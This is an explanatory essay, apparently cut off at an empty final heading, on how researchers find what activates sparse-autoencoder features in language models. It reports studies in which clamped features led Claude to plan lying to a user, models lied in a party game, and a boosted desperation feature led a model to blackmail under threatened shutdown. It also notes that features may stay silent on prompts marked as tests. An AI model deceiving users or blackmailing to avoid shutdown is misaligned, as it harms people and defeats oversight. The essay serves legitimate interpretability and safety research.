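# Finding out what activates an interpretable feature in a neural network

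## Features and the question of what activates them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network as well as its behaviour. Much of this work concerns features, which are directions or units inside a network whose activity tracks something a person can describe, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a computer program. Researchers have found such features in large language models, including some related to deception and biological weapons, and have shown that changing a feature's strength changes what the model writes.

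Explaining what activates a feature requires identifying both the inputs on which it becomes active and the chain of computation that leads from such an input to the active feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They did not find it surprising that safety-relevant features exist in such a model, and wrote that the more interesting question is "when do these features activate?"

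### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. No layer replaces it. Each one reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at one token after layer L is a plain sum:

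x = token embedding + attention outputs of layers 1 to L + MLP outputs of layers 1 to L

The token embedding is the vector the token starts with. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that the additive form matters because it lets researchers divide the computation into contributions from individual parts.

Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers do the adding. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, and adds a weighted blend of their information to the current token's stream. MLP layers work within a single token. One matrix turns the stream into a longer list of numbers, a simple nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and a second matrix turns the list back into a vector the same size as the stream. Each number in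 the long list is a neuron. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of the two parts working together, in which an attention head brings features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one token's stream, and an MLP layer combines them to activate a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature more strongly. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model writes next.

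In this layout, a feature in the residual stream after layer 20, at the fifteenth token of a prompt, can be activated or suppressed only by what happens in layers 1 to 20 at tokens 1 to 15. When a model writes an answer, however, each token it produces becomes input for the next step, so later layers can indirectly influence features at the tokens that follow.

### From neurons to learned features

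A single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons a less suitable unit of study than they first appear. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. Under this hypothesis, the features' directions are nearly perpendicular, and each neuron helps represent many features. Barez and colleagues note that the hypothesis is still unproven for large language models.

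The most common tool for recovering those directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write it as two equations:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here x is the model's vector at one token. The encoder matrix W_enc and the function σ turn x into a much longer list z of feature activations, one for each feature. The function σ sets most of these activations to zero. A simple choice of σ is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder matrix W_dec then builds x̂, an approximation of x, from the few features that remain active. Training makes the gap between x and x̂ small while penalising large activations, so the SAE learns to describe each vector with few features.

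Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. So up to a third of the variance belonged to no feature at all, which matters to anyone who wants a full account of causes. The features were not simply neurons under another name. For 82% of the features they sampled from the smallest SAE, the best-matching neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation of 0.3 or less. (A related network, the transcoder, learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, so that researchers can follow causes through the layer.)

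### Reading and writing

An SAE feature is a pair of directions. Its column of W_enc is the encoder direction, which reads from the residual stream and decides whether the feature switches on. Its row of W_dec is the decoder direction, which the feature writes when it is on. Researchers often identify a feature with its decoder direction alone, and for steering a model that is good enough. For the question of causes the encoder direction is the one that counts. With ReLU, the activation of feature i is

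z_i = max(0, x · e_i + b_i)

where e_i is the encoder direction and b_i is a fixed number, the bias, which acts as a threshold when it is negative. The decoder direction does not appear in the formula.

Because x is a sum, x · e_i is also a sum, with one term for the token embedding and one for each upstream attention head and MLP layer. Suppose the bias is −2, the embedding contributes 0.5, one attention head 1.8, an MLP layer 1.2, and a second head −0.7. The total is 2.8, which exceeds the threshold of 2, so the feature's activation is 0.8. Removing the first head's contribution would turn the feature off, while removing the second head's would raise the activation to 1.5, because that head partly suppresses the feature. This arithmetic covers only the last step. The MLP layer's 1.2 may itself depend on what the first head moved into the residual stream, so a full explanation must also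 trace what produced each contribution.

The angle between the two directions depends on the model. Liu and Deng measured the cosine similarity between the directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In SAEs for Google's open-weight model Gemma-2-9B, the average was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. In SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below the Gemma values throughout.

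They also compared each encoder direction with the model's token embeddings to find the input tokens that tend to activate the feature, and each decoder direction with the unembedding to find the output tokens that the feature promotes. In Llama's early layers, many features matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none matched a coherent group of output tokens. Matches with input tokens nearly disappeared after the first third of the network, and by the final layer more than half of the features matched output tokens. An early Llama feature's decoder direction therefore reveals little about what activates it. In late layers, the token embeddings don't help either, presumably because the encoder reads directions that earlier layers have computed and that don't resemble any single token.

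### How a feature gets its label

SAE training produces features that have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers run a large text collection through the model, record the feature's activation at every token and keep the snippets where it is strongest, called its top activating examples. They can also use the list of output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual automated procedure, in which a language model receives both kinds of evidence and writes a short description of the feature.

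*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a cheap labelling method that relied on examples alone. For each feature, GPT-4.1 received 40 top activating examples, with 32 tokens of surrounding text per example, and wrote an explanation. To score the explanation, a language model used it to predict which of 100 further texts activated the feature. Half of them did, at strengths spread across the feature's range. Labelling 540 features cost about $50, of which $45 went on scoring.

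A label that draws on both sources mixes information about where the feature is active, which comes from the examples, with information about what it does there, which comes from the output tokens. The examples also come from one text collection, and the one Templeton and colleagues used contained none of the human–assistant dialogues on which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) count a good score as evidence that the description predicts activation on text held back from the labelling, but not as evidence about the feature's causal role.

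### Ablation and steering

To find out what a feature does, researchers change its activation and watch the output. Ablation sets the activation to zero, which subtracts the feature's decoder direction, scaled by its activation, from the residual stream. In each layer they sampled, Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 features whose decoder directions promoted a coherent group of tokens. Ablating one of these features changed the logit of its most-promoted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Ablating a comparison feature that was active at the same token and had a decoder direction of similar length changed that logit by about 0.1 or less.

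Steering pushes the activation up or down instead. One way is to add a chosen multiple c of the decoder direction to the residual stream at every token, which is the form that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) give in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*:

steered vector = original vector + c × decoder direction (scaled to length 1)

Templeton and colleagues fixed ("clamped") a feature's activation at a multiple of the largest value they had observed for it, and did not change the part of the residual stream that the SAE failed to reconstruct. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. They mostly used multiples between −10 and 10. Values around 100 times the maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

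Setting a feature to zero and steering with it both change what the feature writes. As Liu and Deng point out, setting it to zero removes that output and so cannot confirm a claim about which inputs activate the feature. Steering bypasses the causes of activation, since the researcher supplies an activation that the prompt did not produce. To test a proposed cause, a researcher has to change something upstream, in the prompt or in an earlier layer, and check whether the feature's activation changes.

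### Four claims about a feature's causes

Someone who reports what activates a feature may be making any of four claims.

1. Known inputs: researchers know some inputs that activate the feature.
2. A traced path: for one prompt, they know the internal steps that switched it on.
3. A general rule: they know a condition that holds across prompts, such that inputs which meet it activate the feature.
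4. Completeness: they know that nothing else activates it.

Top activating examples are enough to show which known inputs activate a feature, and nearly every published feature has them. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all on references to the bridge. Photographs of the bridge also activated it, although they had trained the SAE on text alone.

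A traced path would show, for a single sentence, which heads carried "Golden Gate" to the token "Bridge" and which MLP layers combined the two. The middle-layer SAEs could not show this because they offered no earlier features through which to follow the activation back. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged this limit for their safety-relevant features, writing that a satisfactory analysis "would likely involve understanding the circuits" the features belong to, meaning the sets of connected parts that together carry out a computation. Tracing also requires different evidence from labelling. In the terms that Joshi and colleagues borrow from the theory of causation, a list of activating texts is an association, whereas a claim about what switched the feature on requires an intervention.

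A general rule about what activates a feature needs tests on cases chosen to disprove it. One Sonnet feature activated on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. The researchers found that it also activated on the same mistake in C and Scheme programs, but not on a typing error in ordinary English. "Typos in code" was still too narrow a description, because the feature also activated on division by zero, which involves no misspelling. They settled on errors in code generally, though they did not assume that the feature covered every such error and suspected that many other features represent particular kinds. The same team found it hard to measure how reliably a feature activates on text that fits its description, partly because nobody has an unbiased way to generate such text. Researchers can also establish that a feature responds to coding errors without knowing how the model detects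 them.

A safety assurance would need a complete account of what activates a feature. Suppose a developer finds a feature that, when active, leads a model to help with biological weapons, and wants to promise that it will stay off in ordinary use. The developer can block the prompts known to activate it and use a general rule to identify more. But an odd phrase, an untested language or a trigger hidden in the training data could still activate the feature. Barez and colleagues describe the same danger for internal analysis, using a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations, reports that it found no deception circuit, and misses the one in the other 70%.

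The claim also needs to specify a level of activation. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, so "only the bridge activates it" is false if any activation above zero counts. It may be true of strong activations, which have the most influence on behaviour. A search could refute that version by finding one exception, but it cannot test enough inputs to prove it, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. A proof would have to show from the model's weights that nothing but the bridge can push the feature past the chosen level.

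## Why a feature's label does not reveal its causes

Templeton and colleagues found safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet. As evidence, they report the text on which each feature is most active and, for many features, what Claude wrote when they clamped the feature. The table gives six examples, with each clamp as a multiple of the feature's maximum observed activation.

| Feature | Typical activating text | Clamped at | What Claude then wrote |
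|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities | 5× | A C program with a buffer overflow that never frees its memory |
| Secrecy | Covert operations, discreet behaviour | 5× | A plan, in a scratchpad for reasoning, to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Sycophantic praise | Extravagant compliments | 5× | Lavish praise for a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" |
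| Scam emails | Scam and spam emails | 10× | An email asking for $1,000,000, after refusing the same request without clamping |
| Hatred and slurs | Hateful language | 20× | Racist abuse, alternating with condemnation of its own replies |
| Biding time | People hiding their strength or waiting for revenge | No result reported | |

These results are good evidence about what the first five features do once they are active. But Templeton and colleagues clamped the features at every token, and at strengths that no text in their collection had produced, so the results don't show whether an ordinary conversation would ever activate the secrecy feature. The only evidence for the biding-time feature is its examples, which read like film dialogue and novels, such as a man nursing a grudge for ten years or soldiers waiting to strike. We can't tell from them whether the feature would be active if Claude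 were concealing an ability of its own.

The researchers distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying. They did not think the mere existence of such features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, but wrote that it "compels study of when these features activate".

### A feature with two routes

A toy example shows why the label and the clamping result do not answer that question. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1.0, and four things in the text affect it. A story about deception adds 1.2, an assistant's turn in a dialogue adds 0.7, and a question about the speaker's goals adds 0.6. A notice that the text is a test inhibits the feature, subtracting 0.8.

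| Input | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A story about deception | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| An assistant's turn on another subject | 0.7 | 0 |
| A question about goals in a careers guide | 0.6 | 0 |
| An assistant's turn after a question about its goals | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0.3 |
| The same turn, with a test notice | 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5 | 0 |
| A story about deception, with a test notice | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | 0 |

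Suppose the text collection contains 1,000 stories that activate the feature but only two assistant turns that do. Since the assistant turns activate it slightly more strongly, both would appear among the top 40 examples, along with 38 stories. A language model asked to describe the common pattern will probably write "stories about deception" and treat the two assistant turns as noise.

Sampling more widely makes this worse. In *DECODE*, a paper on a tool for finding faulty labels, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw 20 examples per feature, five from each quarter of the range of activation strength. This is usually sensible, because the top examples alone don't show what a feature does at lower strengths. But here both assistant turns would fall in the strongest quarter with about 250 other snippets, so five draws would include one of them only about 4% of the time.

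Scoring the label would not help much either. A test on 50 randomly chosen activating texts will include an assistant turn about one time in ten, and the label will then lose a point or two out of 100. Kim and colleagues point out that SAE features have no ground-truth explanations to check against, so their tool compares labels from three different language models and treats agreement as a sign of reliability. Here all three models would probably agree on stories. If the collection contains no assistant dialogues, as with Claude 3 Sonnet, none of these procedures can show that the feature activates on them.

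Steering can't recover the missing route because it acts after the routes have met. Let s, a, g and t equal 1 when the story, the assistant turn, the question about goals and the test notice are present, and 0 otherwise. The activation is

z = max(0, 1.2s + 0.7a + 0.6g − 0.8t − 1.0)

Clamping overrides z, so the four inputs no longer determine its value. If Claude then writes something deceptive, the result is equally consistent with a feature that only stories activate and one that only assistant turns activate. Ablation has the same limitation. The effect of a clamp may well vary from prompt to prompt, but that is because the rest of the residual stream varies.

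Of the four claims about causes, only "known inputs" holds in this example. Even for the stories, no path has been traced, since the 1.2 could come from one attention head or from a dozen parts of the network. The general rule "stories about deception activate it" fails when a story carries a test notice, and completeness fails because of the assistant turns. A safety team that checked the feature with prompts marked as tests would see no activation and might wrongly conclude that assistant dialogues were safe.

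### Labels tested against new text

Published feature labels have failed in similar ways. Researchers have often identified "reasoning" features by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and keeping the features that are much more active on the solutions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the top 100 such features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, this made 45% to 90% of the features measurably more active, though some only slightly. In the main experiments, on Gemma-3 models and a DeepSeek model, 23% to 66% of the features showed large effects.

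Some features did not react to inserted words. For 248 of these, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a hypothesis about what each feature detects and two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. None of the 248 met the criteria for a reasoning feature. Many depended on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The criteria were strict, and a feature that responded to both such a cue and some real aspect of reasoning would have failed them. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features. Still, "reasoning" would have been the wrong description of what activated these features.

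A feature can also fail to activate on text that its label describes. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using labels. They gave a language model 15 activating snippets for a feature, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. Most features scored well, but of 1,347 features with high-scoring labels, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor-quality new texts do not seem to explain these failures, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for actual activating text.

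One known reason is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays off because a more specific one such as "algebra" is on. The algebra content then works much like the test notice in the toy case. Tian and colleagues had to exclude most of the features they sampled because those features were too rare or did not activate on shortened snippets, so the remaining ones may be simpler than average.

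The evidence on deception is thinner but bears more directly on the worry. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) wrote a transcript of a party game in which other players demand that the model reveal its faction and lying is the easiest way to win. All 38 models they tried lied at least once. In SAEs for Google's Gemma, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies, though one labelled as secrecy in interactions was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning more than 100 deception-related features up or down did not stop the lying, although the same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

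DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and ran as few as two trials on some models. The labels may be wrong, or they may be right about text that discusses deception, while lying to win a game depends on other features. Either way, anyone who used the labels to predict when these features would be active would have been wrong about most of the lies.

### Features that look alike

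An accurate label can still fit more than one feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. Some of the notes accompanying this label mention algebra or scientific contexts, and others mention several languages, but the label leaves out these details.

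McCann found that more than half of the labels used more than once appeared at two or more layers. This makes it a problem to infer a feature's causes from its label. A plural-noun feature at layer 20 can depend on seventeen layers that one at layer 3 cannot, so the same label can't describe the upstream computation of both.

In a post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner studied features that look alike in more than their labels. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two features were active on the same token of the prompt. Both had top activating examples about green, and both promoted "green" as an output. Inhibiting Feature A did not change the answer, but inhibiting Feature B changed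 it from "Green" to "Red".

The researchers then identified the later features that Features A and B connect to most strongly, using weights calculated from the model and adjusted for how often features are active together. Feature A connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and Feature B to features for colour names, including one that promotes the word "green". They therefore expected Feature A to matter when the model was asked for the hex value of green. Inhibiting Feature A on that prompt changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

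They repeated the comparison with ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely, with different information about them each time. The score for the correct feature was

normalized rank = (its rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

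| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted output tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Given just the activating examples, Opus did only slightly better than chance. The test used only ten groups, which were deliberately hard, and Anthropic asks readers to treat such posts like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

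The same researchers tried the method on several features related to desperation. In their test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. One of the features connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Increasing that one feature's activation led the model to blackmail, but increasing any of the others did not.

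These findings all concern downstream links, meaning what a feature influences. Nobody in the study examined what had activated the two green features, which may have had the same upstream causes or entirely different ones. The score of 0.457 shouldn't be applied to upstream questions either, because activating examples are evidence about inputs and ought to be more useful there. But examples and promoted tokens don't measure a feature's connections, so two features can match on both and still have different connections, and I see no reason why that should be true only of outgoing ones. A direct test would take features with similar examples, remove a particular earlier feature, and check which of them stop activating.

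### What a label narrows down

A label is still a useful place to start because it helps researchers find prompts that activate the feature, which they need before they can trace its causes. It can also narrow down the possible causes. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the descriptions of four features fitted the text, using roughly 1,000 activations for each, and the fit was close where a feature was strongly active. So an unrelated cause can't account for many of the strong activations in that collection, although it could account for a few, or for many in another kind of text.

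We can learn more from features that are active on very different inputs. The unsafe-code feature responds to vulnerable programs, general discussion of vulnerabilities, and images of people bypassing security measures. A related feature for backdoors responds to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. No single word or piece of code syntax can explain these responses. A natural explanation is that earlier layers extract something that the programs, prose and pictures have in common, and the feature responds to that. If so, there is some reason to expect the feature to be active on new kinds of input too, including assistant dialogues, which the text collection lacked. Templeton and colleagues give this as a reason for optimism, but call the observations very preliminary.

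Yet the same evidence implies more than one route, at least early on, because a photograph and a C program enter the model as different inputs. The activating examples don't show where the routes join. They may merge into a shared concept several layers before the feature, which would make it reasonable to predict new cases. Or they may meet only in the feature's own sum, as in the toy example.

Matched inputs can narrow down the cause further. One Sonnet feature is active on the names of functions that add numbers. The researchers wrote a program in which a function called "bar" does no arithmetic but calls another function that adds, and the feature was active on "bar". When "bar" instead called a function that multiplies, the feature was off, even though the program still defined an adding function elsewhere, so a plus sign in the text can't be the cause. The model must have computed what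 "bar" does, but the comparison doesn't show how.

### Whether the feature belongs to the model

A feature may depend as much on the SAE's training as on the language model, which calls into question the assumption so far that the model contains a feature whose causes one could find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B.

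A good label did not guarantee that a feature would recur. One feature in a smaller model had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865, but the feature's similarity to its counterpart in the second SAE was only 0.10. McCann also cites Heap and colleagues, who found that labels score about as well for SAEs trained on transformers with random weights as for SAEs trained on transformers that have learned from data.

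Later work is more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small older model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features appeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. The unstable features mostly responded to surface forms such as word fragments and punctuation, and removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in each run, as if each SAE had divided that region differently.

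The 30% and the 75% are not directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller model and a smaller dictionary. They also matched features only by decoder direction, which doesn't establish whether the recurring features activate on the same inputs. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, so it may be even lower for an SAE with 34 million features. Since Templeton and colleagues describe only one SAE of each size, their results can't show whether the biding-time feature would reappear in a second training run.

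A large effect on the model's output also doesn't show what activates a feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features with large ablation effects often depend on the random seed. In the affected models, these features mainly reconstruct a single dominant direction in the activations.

I think tracing is still useful despite this objection. Even an accidental feature's activation depends on the model's own vector through the encoder, so the feature has real causes in the network, and a trace can identify them correctly. But it is unclear how much such a trace explains. Another SAE might have separate features for stories about deception and for assistant turns, in which case the two-route feature in the toy example would not exist. Templeton and colleagues similarly note that some results might change if an SAE grouped concepts about AI or dishonesty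 differently, though they had seen no evidence of this. Before tracing a feature, a researcher can train a second SAE from a different seed and check whether it has a feature with nearly the same encoder direction.

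## Finding the inputs that activate the feature

The first practical step in tracing a feature's causes is to find a text on which the feature is active, and preferably a nearly identical text on which it is not. The researcher only has to run text through the model and read the feature's activation, without knowing anything about the earlier layers. This can establish known inputs, the most modest of the four claims about causes, and it often leads the researcher to correct the feature's label.

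### Collecting examples

Most researchers begin with the top activating examples from a large text collection, but some weaker ones are worth adding. Tian and colleagues ran 2 million tokens of text through Google's Gemma 2 2B and kept 15 snippets for each feature. They took the ten with the strongest activations and drew the other five at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen.

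The snippets also have to be long enough. Tian and colleagues kept ten tokens on either side of the activating token, and many features then failed to activate on some of their own snippets. In SAEs with 65,000 features, 51% of the features they checked were active on fewer than 90% of their snippets, and in SAEs with a million features, 79% were. Later tokens can't affect a feature's activation, so either text more than ten tokens back or the token's position in the text must have contributed. A snippet that contains only the sentence around the activating word may therefore leave out part of the cause.

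The choice of text collection affects the label too. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) showed that the top examples for a single neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, could suggest one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. SAE features are usually easier to describe than neurons, but they have the same problem. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature whose top examples suggested recent celebrities, although text about famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another feature had a misleading description on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, and actually activated mostly on the number "1".

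Identifying what activates a feature is difficult partly because properties of text occur together in any collection. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) point out in *ADAPT* that if a topic tends to appear in one language, it is hard to tell from examples whether the feature detects the topic or the language. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report a case like this in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. An automatic label described a feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but further tests suggested that it detected informal French phrasing.

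### Testing a hypothesis

A useful hypothesis predicts both when the feature will be on and when it will be off. The two-route feature in the earlier toy example would probably receive the label "stories about deception". To test this label, a researcher would write new stories about deception, along with stories of similar length and style in which nobody deceives anyone. The researcher should also try deception outside stories, such as in a news report about fraud or a dialogue in which an assistant lies. If those texts activate the feature, "stories" is too narrow. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando test each hypothesis with 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls.

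Texts that fit a feature's description but don't activate it are especially informative, because they never appear in a list of activating examples. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B that Neuronpedia described as English negative contractions with "n't". It activated on "can't" but not at all on "won't" or "don't". Control texts can also rule out a simpler explanation. A feature in Gemma 2 2B activated on locks in program code, which stop two parts of a program from using the same data at once. It did not activate on "He turned the lock on the door", so it does not simply detect the word "lock".

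A language model can write the test texts, but it may do better with examples than with a description of the feature. When Tian and colleagues added automatically generated descriptions to their prompt, the resulting texts were less likely to activate the feature. They attribute this to descriptions that were too general or imprecise.

### Changing one token at a time

A researcher who has found a text that activates a feature can change one token and run the model again to see whether that token matters. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this method to check their labels in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. One feature in the last layer of GPT-2 small was active on words such as "itself" and "myself". In the sentence "He said that himself was hungry", its activation at "himself" was 1.35, and it fell to 0 when they replaced that word with "him".

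Another feature's activation changed with the punctuation at the end of an otherwise identical sentence. It was 6.07 on a full stop, 3.74 on an exclamation mark, 3.47 on a question mark and 0 on a comma. The feature therefore seems to respond to marks that end a sentence, and most strongly to full stops.

A single swap can change more than one property. Replacing "himself" with "him" removes the ending "-self", but also replaces a reflexive pronoun with an ordinary one, so the swap doesn't show whether the feature depends on spelling or grammar. It would help to test "selfish", which contains "self" but isn't a reflexive pronoun, and "each other", which is grammatically similar to "himself" but spelled differently.

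Changing one part of a text at a time can also mislead when several parts contribute to the activation. In the toy example, a text that combines a story about deception, an assistant's turn and a question about its goals gives 1.2 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.5. This is 1.5 above the threshold of 1.0, so the activation is 1.5. Removing the story lowers the activation to 0.3, removing the assistant's turn lowers it to 0.8, and removing the question lowers it to 0.9. The feature stays on in each case, so a researcher who recorded only "on" or "off" would conclude that none of the parts mattered. Recording the size of each change shows that all three contribute, and removing parts in pairs shows which combinations are enough to activate the feature.

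Text that inhibits the feature is easier to miss, because researchers rarely experiment on texts that don't activate it. In the toy example, the activation is 0 on a deception story with a test notice, and deleting the notice raises it to 0.2. The same changes are therefore worth making to texts that fit the hypothesis but don't activate the feature.

### Testing in the format of deployment

A deployed model usually receives a developer's standing instructions, special markers that separate the turns, earlier messages and perhaps the output of software tools, rather than an isolated snippet. Any of these could activate or inhibit a feature. In one specially trained model, for example, a feature for the biases of reward models (models that score answers during training) was active in every chat.

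The researcher should therefore repeat the tests with the full format around each text, and measure the activation on the turn markers and the model's answer as well as on the user's message. A neutral message such as "What is the capital of France?" is a useful control. If the feature is active on it, the format alone may activate the feature. If an activating snippet stops working inside the format, something in the surrounding text may be inhibiting the feature. *ContextBench* and similar tools search mainly over short passages, but *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts both the template and the surrounding context to find what activates a feature.

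### How reliably features respond to matching text

Even a careful set of examples may make a feature seem more dependable than it is. Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts matching the examples that activate it. For the results in the previous section, they sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature SAE trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and kept 2,061 after the exclusions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new texts from the snippets alone, so a wrong label cannot explain low sensitivity.

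Of the features whose labels scored 0.9 or more, about 6% (82 features) missed at least half of the new texts. Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24, so a label's score is a weak predictor of whether the feature will respond to a new text that matches the label.

The human check on these results was small. The judges, who did not know where each text came from, saw 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature and only 24 that had activated it, so the gap between 79% and 83% is about one text. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated to the examples.

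Some of the low scores may still be artefacts. In about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word that was supposed to activate the feature, and these texts more often failed to activate it. Tian and colleagues think this might explain three of the eight features with high interpretability scores and zero sensitivity.

Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. Adjusting for how common the features were did not remove the decline, which also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs. A larger dictionary has more specific features, but on average they are somewhat less likely to activate on text that seems to match them.

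#### Feature absorption

Feature absorption, in which "algebra" keeps "maths" off, lowers sensitivity because SAE training rewards the arrangement, as Chanin and colleagues showed in 2024.

Suppose that a model represents every text about maths with a direction m, and that algebra adds a second direction a. Both have length 1 and are perpendicular. An algebra text then has the vector m + a, and an SAE could reconstruct it in two ways:

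- A maths feature writes m and an algebra feature writes a. Each has an activation of 1, so the total is 2.
- The algebra feature writes the combined direction m + a, scaled to length 1. Its activation is √2, or about 1.41, and the maths feature is off.

Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower total activation, and training penalises large activations. The encoder could learn to keep the maths feature on for other maths but off for algebra by using the direction m − a for that feature. This gives 1 on a geometry text with the vector m, and 1 − 1 = 0 on an algebra text.

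When a general feature is off on text that fits its label, a researcher should therefore check which more specific features are on. A deception feature, for example, could be off during a particular kind of lying if that kind had its own feature. Absorption might explain why DeLeeuw and colleagues found deception features inactive during lies while a secrecy feature was active, although their experiment did not test for it.

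#### Competition between features

In a TopK SAE, the function σ keeps only the k highest-scoring features at each token, so a feature can also turn off because other features score higher. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked whether the features active on the original stayed active in SAEs for GPT-2. For less common features, which were active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 when k rose from 32 to 128. Changing the dictionary size made a difference of only about 0.02. Among features closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

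These results conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with dictionary size and rose when more features were active at once. Huang and colleagues used much smaller dictionaries, concentrated on less common features and tested paraphrases instead of newly written texts. It is unclear which of these differences matters. Regardless, anyone studying a TopK SAE should record a feature's score before the cutoff as well as its final activation. If the feature is inactive on a new text but its score has hardly changed, the text still contains what the feature detects, and other features scored high enough to push it out of the top k.

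### Optimising text to activate a feature

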